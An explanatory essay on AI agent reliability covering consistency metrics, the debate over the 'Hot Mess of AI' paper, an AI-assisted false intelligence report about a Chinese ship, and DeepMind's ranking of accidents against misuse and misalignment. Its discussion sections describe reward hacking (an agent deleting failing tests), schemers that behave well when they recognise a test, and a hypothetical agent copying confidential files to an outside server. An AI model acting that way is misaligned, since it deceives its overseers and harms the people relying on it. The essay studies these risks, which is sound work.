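To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times. If the agent succeeds in a share q of the runs, the task scores (2q − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20 scores 1. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, although its average success rate is also 80%. The first agent is easier to work with, because its owner can learn which 20 tasks not to give it.

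The 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the tasks came from GAIA and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Over that period, success rates rose considerably, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of that score and reported it separately, because averaging could hide rare but disastrous failures.

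The components did not all improve at the same rate. Results stayed inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still had trouble when a request was reworded. Calibration clearly improved, but on GAIA the models got no better at telling their successes from their failures. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

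The consistency score makes progress look worse than it is. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. If it starts succeeding half the time, its score falls to 0, even though its user is better off. Some of the lack of improvement in consistency may therefore come from tasks that agents used to fail every time and now sometimes complete. This can't explain the weak results for rewording or for recognising failure. The study also used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26, and it ended before the strongest models of late 2026 were released.

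METR's data seem to conflict with this. In its 2025 paper, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the headline 50% horizon, which doubled every 212. Both findings can be true, because agents have become much more reliable on any given task but people also give them longer ones. Someone who always assigns tasks at the limit of the 50% horizon will see half of them fail, however good the models become.

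On this evidence, reliability has improved, but more slowly than capability. Agents can now attempt work that takes an expert many hours, but the length of task they can complete 99 times out of 100 is unknown and may be very short. This gap matters most when nobody reviews the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate can be useful to a programmer who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

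*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

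## Whether failures are random or systematic

An agent that fails a task ten times may repeat one mistake or make a different one each time. Consistent failures can be a sign that a system is pursuing an unintended goal, while inconsistent failures look more like industrial accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind becomes more common as models reason for longer and get larger. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

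In their example of an accident, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. In the classic example of a wrong goal, a paperclip company tells an AI to maximise production, and the AI overthrows governments to build more factories. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had compared the two possibilities in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). The paperclip story depends on a superintelligent AI also being extremely consistent, but humans are intelligent and often act against their own aims.

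### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its error then has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and approaches 1 as variance accounts for more of the error.

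An answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the answer and the target, which is 0 for A and 1 + 1 = 2 for any other option.

A model that always picks B has an error of 2. Its answers never differ from their average, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

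A model that picks the correct answer, A, half the time and spreads its errors evenly over B, C and D has an average error of 1. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), so bias² is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3. That leaves a variance of 2/3 and an error-incoherence of 2/3.

| Answers to one question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
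| Always wrong, spread evenly over three options | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Random guesses among all four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, errors spread evenly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the last row, whenever the model is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9 because switching between a right and a wrong answer counts as variance. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors fall on one option, its error is 2(1−p) and its bias² is 2(1−p)². The variance is therefore 2p(1−p), and the error-incoherence is p.

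A low value doesn't imply a wrong goal either. The model that always picks B may have learned a common misconception from its training data.

### Longer reasoning

The main experiments used three commercial reasoning models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the open Qwen3 family. They covered four kinds of test:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
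- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic subjects.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about safety, for example whether the model would accept changes to its training goals.

Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt. On SWE-bench, they calculated bias and variance for each automatic test. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, its error is 0.2, bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. For the main multiple-choice results, they used a related formula based on logarithms, but squared error showed the same pattern.

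Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions on every test and for every model. Some answers to the safety questions varied widely. On a question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every new answer.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have caused the rise. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found a similar pattern on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by number of actions.

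This comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument can support only one or two options, while a long one can make several look plausible. A run may also be long because two answers were nearly tied from the start. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be mostly a symptom of an unstable answer. An unusually long run is still a useful warning sign that gives the user a reason to try again and compare the results.

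### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Results for model size were mixed. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models made more consistent errors on questions that needed little reasoning, but less consistent errors on those that needed the most. On the hardest MMLU questions, errors also became less consistent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

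Both bias and variance shrank as models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly, so error-incoherence rose. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6, and a larger one has 0.2 and 0.4. The total error halves from 1.2 to 0.6, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the best value. The task resembles walking to the bottom of a bowl. A conventional program generated thousands of paths downhill, and the models learned to predict the next step from the current position. In the test, each model had to take 2,048 steps, starting each one from its own previous prediction, so that errors could carry forward.

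A consistent drift towards some point other than the bottom would count as bias, and a scatter of end points would count as variance. Bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is their most direct evidence about goals, but the target was a point in four-dimensional space and the training data always led to it.

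They also cite a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay. Four people listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how consistently each entity pursued its goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. These rankings are the opinions of eleven people, so they are weak evidence about the errors of AI.

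A critic called the results on model size mixed at best. A co-author replied that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two were the survey and the artificial optimiser. Results were mixed in the third setting, the only one that used ordinary language models.

### Averaging runs, and errors that agree

Averaging E independent answers leaves bias unchanged and divides variance by E. For the model that is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly, averaging four answers cuts variance from 2/3 to 1/6, total error from 1 to 1/2, and error-incoherence from 2/3 to 1/3. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, using averages of up to 32 answers.

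Averaging is harder when an agent acts on the world. A system can run a calculation 32 times and combine the results, but a command to delete a live database takes effect the first time it runs. The system could still compare several proposed commands before carrying one out, as the voting system for the Towers of Hanoi did.

Agreement among wrong answers limits what voting can do. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured this agreement in two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

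This does not necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, because the two measures differ. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, whereas error-incoherence also counts switches between right and wrong. In the last row of the table, for example, the model's wrong answers always agree, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9. Althoubi also switched reasoning on and off, while the main result of Hägele and colleagues concerns natural differences in reasoning length.

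The practical effect was small, because reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of questions that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics set, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

### Do the results say anything about goals?

RobertM, a user of the web forum LessWrong, raised several objections in February 2026 in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One is that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large the error is. For example, if variance is 0.001 and the bias term is 0.000001, variance makes up 99.9% of the error, but the model hardly ever fails. RobertM sees no reason to rule out that such a model would competently pursue a harmful goal.

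In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an author replied that this would be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. The author also stressed that the study is about what failures look like when they occur, and that AI companies try to reduce total error without trying to change its composition.

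The reply is reasonable for many small failures, which are less likely to add up if they point in different directions. It is less reassuring about a single severe failure. Suppose an agent copies confidential files to an outside server in one run out of ten, always by the same competent method, and does its job properly in the other nine. By the formula above, its error-incoherence is 0.9. The measure compares runs with one another and doesn't show whether the actions within one run fit together.

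RobertM also objects that a wrong answer usually reflects a lack of ability. A small model that can't find the bottom of the bowl has a large bias, but it isn't optimizing for a different point. The same applies to most multiple-choice errors, including the consistent ones. The author replied that trends measured on small systems have often predicted the behaviour of large ones, and are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. Trends in the total error have held over a wide range of model sizes, but the trend here differs between easy and hard questions and between model families, so it is unclear which one to extend.

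The disagreement about scheming is harder to settle. A schemer is a model that hides a goal of its own and waits for a chance to pursue it. RobertM argues that the study basically assumes that schemers don't exist. The author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true if the test measures that outcome. But a schemer that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would show no such bias there, and if its remaining errors were random, its results would look the same as a harmless model's.

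David Johnston, another user of the forum, defended part of the argument. If training produces a very capable system with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, because a capable system has no reason to choose a worse route at random. For example, an AI trained to play a video game ran to the right-hand end of the level every time, although its developers wanted it to collect a coin. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against a capable system with a fixed wrong goal. Johnston called the study's evidence "extremely weak" but welcomed having any way to investigate the question.

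Variation can also be the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and someone who asks a model for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Another commenter pointed out that such behaviour could count as incoherent under the measure even when it works well.

### What the authors changed

An author accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was confusing. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether different runs produce the same error. "Coherence" also suggests making few errors, or making the same kind of error throughout one run.

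The authors then revised their blog post. The table compares some of the original wording, as RobertM quotes it, with the current version.

| Original post | Revised post |
|---|---|
| "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
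| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |

They also replaced a point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about the limits of their method, which needs a well-defined right answer and so can't measure much about open-ended or hidden goals.

*The Hot Mess of AI* also narrowed its claim between versions. Its conference abstract stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while its revised abstract limits this to their failures. Both versions forecast that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments support the narrower claim much better than they support this forecast.

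### Evidence from newer models

All the commercial models in the study date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for the leading models of late 2026. Some newer studies do measure how much results vary between runs.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports tests in which agents repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for OpenAI's GPT-Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet, which shows that inconsistency remains common and differs greatly between models. On a larger set of 87 tasks, about 22% of the variance in Sonnet's scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest came from differences between tasks. That 22% is a share of the variation in scores, not of the error, so it does not measure error-incoherence.

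Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. As tasks became harder, some models succeeded or failed steadily more consistently across runs, while others became steadily less consistent. A model can become more consistent by failing every time, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the finding about longer reasoning.

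When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on long tasks, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, had mixed results on another third and always failed on the rest. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and the mixed tasks succeeded half the time, the average error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Only the mixed tasks have any variance, 0.25 each, so the average variance is 0.25/3 = 0.083. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore about 17%. Other success rates on the mixed tasks would lower this figure or barely raise it.

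On these fairly long tasks, most of GPT-5's error was therefore bias, which fits poorly with the general statement that errors on long tasks are mostly variance. This isn't evidence of a wrong goal, because GPT-5 may have lacked a skill that the tasks required. It may also have failed for a different reason each time, since six different failures count as the same error under pass-or-fail scoring.

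### What follows for research

Random errors can have different causes, which need different remedies. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, distinguishes three and suggests how to identify them:

- The agent had the important information, but it lost influence during a long task. Repeating the information just before the decision should correct the error.
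- The agent never looked for the information. Prompting it to ask or check before a risky step should help.
- The agent had the information and still chose the harmful action. Neither change would help, so the problem probably lies in what training taught it to prefer.

The post predicts that the first cause explains most of the inconsistency in long runs, but it offers no experiment to support this. The PocketOS deletion looks more like the second cause, since the agent later wrote that it had not checked whether the test and live systems shared a volume. Researchers could try both remedies on recorded failures with little effort.

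Hägele and colleagues argue for a shift within alignment research towards reward hacking and goal misspecification, without concluding that the field matters less. They consider work on these problems relatively more important than trying to constrain a perfect optimiser that has acquired a goal of its own. Goal misspecification means that developers train a model towards something other than what they want. Reward hacking is a common result, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended work. For instance, developers who reward a programming agent whenever all tests pass may end up with one that deletes the failing tests.

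They divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Better models should shrink the first gap, along with the variance. The second gap stays, because if training rewards a programming agent for deleting failing tests, a more capable agent will delete them more reliably. If the training goal is wrong, error-incoherence should fall as models improve, and the remaining failures should become more systematic.

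The authors believe none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified goal, so the experiments don't test this prediction. Researchers could test it directly by training models of several sizes on a reward with a known flaw, running each model many times on the same tasks, and measuring how often the runs exploit the flaw in the same way.

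## The AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had written the report with the help of AI, and a chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error and stopped the operation.

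Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources. Other outlets have mostly retold their article. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* give this order of events:

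1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, which consists of intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components.
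3. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage.

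Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ynet attributes the claims about the boarding team and the aircraft to all four sources. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the boarding team claim to two of them, and the aircraft claim to one of those two and a third person. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says in its subtitle that the military "nearly attacked" the ship, but the only operation CNN described was a boarding.

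The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). US Central Command, which is in charge of American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

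### What may have gone wrong in the chatbot's answer

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of classified databases suggests a government system, since a public chatbot has no access to them, but the analyst could have pasted classified material into a public one. The difference may not matter much for reliability. According to TechSpot, an official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. Such a system would work much like the legal research tools that retrieve real judgments and still misdescribe some of them.

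It is also unclear how much of the error was the model's and how much the analyst's. The Straits Times blames the analyst in its summary line and the chatbot in the article itself. At least four explanations fit what CNN reported:

- The model invented the nuclear components, and nothing in its sources mentioned them.
- It misread a genuine entry. Some pumps and valves are used both in ordinary factories and in uranium enrichment, and the model may have turned "could be used for" into "is for".
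- One of the sources was wrong, and the model repeated it.
- The analyst's question suggested the answer. "Which of these goods could belong to a nuclear weapons program?" invites a list even if the right answer is "none".

Only the first is clearly confabulation. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", but three US senators who later wrote to the Pentagon referred more cautiously to "potential AI-hallucination". A record of the conversation would probably settle the question by showing what the analyst asked and which passages the system retrieved.

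The explanations also call for different remedies. Checking the answer against the manifest would immediately expose an invented item, and it would expose a misread one if the person checking knew what the part was normally used for. It might not expose an error that came from an intercepted message. To catch that error, someone would have to ask how reliable the message was.

### How the claim gained authority

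The claim about the cargo became more convincing at each step, although nobody added any evidence for it.

| Stage | What the next reader received | What that reader could no longer easily see |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | A conclusion about the cargo | Which record supported it, if any did |
| The analyst formats the report | A document that looked like any other intelligence report | That a chatbot had drawn the conclusion |
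| The report circulates | The same document, arriving through official channels | Whether anyone else had checked the original records |
| Commanders plan the operation | Orders, aircraft and a boarding team | How much depended on one report |

The last column is partly an inference. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they looked more closely, so the report can't have made it obvious. The inference rests mainly on this.

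Schuler points out that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had some reason to trust that format because, before chatbots, an analyst had to write each report and would normally have had to consider where every statement came from. A model can now produce the same document in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone has done this work.

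Rewriting can also make an uncertain claim sound certain. Suppose a chatbot first answers that some items "may be consistent with" a weapons program. A model asked for a crisp summary may shorten this to "the ship is carrying weapons components", and a reader of the summary cannot tell that the original claim was weaker. It is unknown whether this happened to the report on the Chinese ship.

If the finished report had gone into a database that the chatbot searches, a second analyst who asked about the same ship might have received the same false claim, now with an official document to support it. The two reports would then have seemed to confirm each other, although both came from one mistake.

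One remedy is to attach the supporting record to each important claim. A commander could then have someone check whether the manifest lists the components. Labelling the whole report "AI-assisted" would be easier but less useful, because if most reports eventually carry that label, it won't help anyone decide which ones to check.

### Automation bias among analysts and commanders

The analyst had access to intelligence about the manifest but still passed on the chatbot's error. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, as it is for the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases without looking them up.

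Two recent studies described in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) suggest that the tendency is common among people who use chatbots. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

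The Wharton result is a reason to doubt that a warning is enough. Users went along with the AI even when they knew about a specific mistake, and a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is only a general warning. The Princeton result is more worrying for intelligence work, where analysts often begin with a suspicion. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a suspicious ship may become more certain without learning anything. But neither result shows how often a trained analyst would miss a false cargo identification.

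Time pressure probably makes analysts less likely to check an AI's answers. TechSpot reports that analysts face growing pressure to use AI to get reports out faster. But CNN's account doesn't establish that this analyst was in a hurry, and one with plenty of time might have trusted the answer too.

Automation bias explains the commanders' behaviour less well. They apparently thought they were reading an ordinary report by a human analyst, so they were trusting their own organisation. Training them to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped unless they knew a chatbot was involved.

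An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give analysts a mix of true and false AI-written cargo reports, and randomly vary whether each report carried a warning, whether it linked to the relevant line of the manifest, and how much time the analyst had. The true reports would be necessary because, with only false ones, a warning that made analysts reject everything would look like a perfect safeguard, even though it would lead the navy to ignore real weapons shipments.

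### The check that stopped the operation

Officials caught the error by going back to the report and asking what it was based on. Their reason for checking is unknown. They may have followed a routine for operations of this kind, or the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have made somebody nervous. If they checked because the ship was Chinese, a false report about a less sensitive ship might not have been caught.

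Schuler writes that CNN found different military and intelligence organisations using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon does have principles under which its AI should be traceable, reliable and governable. A report whose readers couldn't tell that a chatbot had identified the cargo is hard to reconcile with the principle of traceability.

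Supporters of human review can fairly count the case as a success, because the error wasted some effort but did not lead to a boarding. However, the check came at the last moment, after the analyst, the people who received the report and those who planned the operation had all missed the false claim.

More reviewers would not necessarily have caught the error sooner, because the number who check the original records matters more than the number who approve the report. Suppose a reviewer who checks the records misses 20% of errors. If three reviewers check them and make their mistakes independently, all three will miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If one checks the records and the other two read only the finished report, the figure stays close to 20%, because the other two are unlikely to notice an error in a well-written report.

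Testing the model in advance also has limits. If the government added its own intelligence to a commercial product, the developer's tests would not have covered the combination. The government could test the combined system, but that would not help if an analyst used a different chatbot. Even a good test gives only an average error rate, so a commander still wouldn't know whether a particular report was wrong.

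A boarding also leaves more time for a check than many military operations do, because aircraft and a boarding team first have to reach the ship, while an air strike on a building can leave much less. In their letter, the senators cited the ship incident alongside an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. According to TechSpot, the strike hit a school and killed 168 people, mostly children, and AI targeting based on old information may have contributed. That error would be due to outdated data rather than confabulation, and AI's role in it is less clear than in the ship incident. The Decoder reports in the full title of *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that the military "missed a note saying one was a school". If so, the correct information existed, but human review did not get it to the people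 who needed it.

The Decoder also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But Shanahan said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Reviewers can't catch many mistakes if too few people have the skill to do the job.

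The Pentagon's current policy is to move faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A requirement to trace every sentence of every report to its source would be such a barrier. A narrower rule would slow the work much less. It could, for instance, require a second analyst to check the original records whenever a report could lead to the use of force against another country's ship.

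### What a near miss shows about severity and frequency

The case is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot error can lead to a very dangerous situation. A false sentence about a ship's cargo reached, or very nearly reached, an armed boarding team, without an attacker or a system with aims of its own.

The consequences of a boarding are less certain. According to The Maritime Executive, it would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident with China. War would have required further steps. If, for illustration, a boarding had a 10% chance of leading to shooting, and shooting had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of war would have been 1%. That would not justify saying the report "almost started a war", but it would still be an alarming risk for two countries with nuclear weapons to run over a mistake about cargo. The risk is also relevant to the argument that mistakes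 are unlikely to cause severe harm.

The case shows much less about how often such errors happen. One near miss in 1,000 AI-assisted reports would be a far higher rate than one in a million, and the number of reports is not public. The number of near misses is not public either. The public learned of this one only when people who knew about it talked to journalists some months later. Unlike court filings, intelligence reports usually have no opponent who checks them, so a false one that doesn't lead to a dramatic operation may never come to light.

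According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. The incident was therefore probably not unique, but "comparable" could mean anything from another planned boarding to a wrong name that someone corrected the same day.

The investigation the senators requested could produce better evidence. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate both incidents. The senators also want to know whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed.

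To estimate the failure rate, the inspectors would have to count the AI-assisted reports and compare a random sample of them, including reports nobody had questioned, with the original records, because a list of further failures would not show how common failures are.

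## Ranking mistakes against malicious use and misalignment

People who work on AI safety have to decide how much time and money to spend on errors that nobody intends. Google DeepMind was unusually explicit about this in April 2025, when Shah and colleagues ranked mistakes below misuse and misalignment as a source of severe harm and left them out of their research programme. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's short public summary, calls the same category "accidents" and also concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

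The ranking is about future systems more than present chatbots. The researchers have in mind an AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### DeepMind's argument

Shah and colleagues define a mistake as "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" from a system that did not know the outputs would cause harm. In one of their examples, an AI agent runs a power grid without knowing that a transmission line needs maintenance. The agent overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

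The researchers say severe harm must be on the scale of humanity, but they set no exact threshold. They exclude harm that happens regularly, so a fatal crash of a self-driving car doesn't count, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen all the time. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts. They leave society to decide the cases in between.

By that standard, thousands of invented court cases do not count as severe harm, and neither does a deleted database. The researchers set a high threshold because harms above it need a different approach. With most technologies, developers can release a product gradually, watch for problems and fix them. That doesn't work if the first problem is a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theory before any test.

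The argument for the ranking runs as follows:

1. A mistake involves no adversary. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the window, but a wrong calculation doesn't look for a way around the safeguards.
2. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should therefore work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones.
3. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The researchers concede that this partly reflects their high threshold.
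4. Severe harm from AI mistakes should therefore be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and further precautions can reduce it.

The body of the paper gives two more reasons. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop a deliberate attack should also stop an error. And many people are already working to make AI more capable, which reduces mistakes, so a safety team can contribute more by working on other problems.

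Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, whose risks scientists have already pointed out. The other is military use, because competition may lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. The AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship is a military case, so it doesn't contradict the ranking.

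The paper lists four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes:

- Make AI more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a shield, a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. One such shield kept an AI that cooled data centres within safe operating limits.
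- Deploy in stages, starting where little can go wrong, as developers of self-driving cars have done.

Making a system more capable is an imperfect remedy for mistakes because it also makes the system more useful to attackers and doesn't supply missing information. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors often pass on important facts by word of mouth. An AI that sees only the digital records will lack those facts, however capable it is.

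### Testing the premises

Society's good record on human mistakes isn't enough to rank them below misuse. In their chapter on misuse, Shah and colleagues write that laws, police forces and social norms have also been "fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm". The ranking therefore depends on a prediction that AI will weaken the protections against malice more than the protections against mistakes. They give good reasons to expect weaker protections against malice. AI could supply attackers with expertise, help them avoid detection and do work that once required accomplices. But AI may also weaken the protections against mistakes.

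#### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 water companies each employ a chemist who has a 1% chance per year of making a dangerous error. On average, about ten companies will have such an error each year. If the chemists err independently, the chance of more than 30 errors in one year is below one in ten million. Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, and a single flaw affects every copy. The average could still be ten errors a year, but with a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 companies make the error at once.

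According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents that share a base model or tools may fail together in this way, though there is little evidence yet from systems in real use.

The best reply is that a shared flaw is also easier to find and repair. Engineers can learn about every copy by testing one, and can fix them all with one update, whereas 1,000 chemists would each need training. If ten companies adopt the model first, they may discover the flaw before the other 990 adopt the model. Copies also don't always fail together. Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks often vary between runs.

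This reply works well for flaws that show up often. It is weaker for a flaw whose trigger is rare and reaches every copy at about the same time. If the model miscalculates the dose only after a major flood, the tests may not include a flood and the first ten companies may not experience one.

#### Actions too fast for a reviewer

PocketOS lost its database within seconds of the agent's decision. A precaution that relies on a supervisor noticing the problem in time may work well with human staff, but it won't protect against an agent that acts this quickly.

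Shields address much of this objection because they also work at machine speed, but someone has to specify in advance what is safe. Engineers can state the permitted temperature of a server room, but nobody has a simple rule for whether a claim in an intelligence report is true. In such work, people have to delay the steps that can't be undone, which gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

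#### Harm that builds up slowly

Under DeepMind's definition, a mistake happens over a period short enough for the surrounding circumstances to stay roughly the same. An agent that takes a thousand actions in one afternoon can still make a mistake. But if a planning system slightly underestimates a hospital's future patients because nobody told it about new housing, and the hospital closes a few beds every year on its advice, the shortage may become serious only after ten years. That harm would fall under structural risks, which the paper also leaves out.

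Shah and colleagues draw the line there because slow harm leaves time to correct it, and the correction usually requires changes in institutions more than changes to a model. But time helps only if someone is checking. A false citation stayed in an English prosecution file for more than five months before the defence lawyers found it.

#### Precautions that nobody takes

The conclusion also depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI, which they don't always do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This supports DeepMind's claim that ordinary engineering works, but also shows that developers and users often neglect it.

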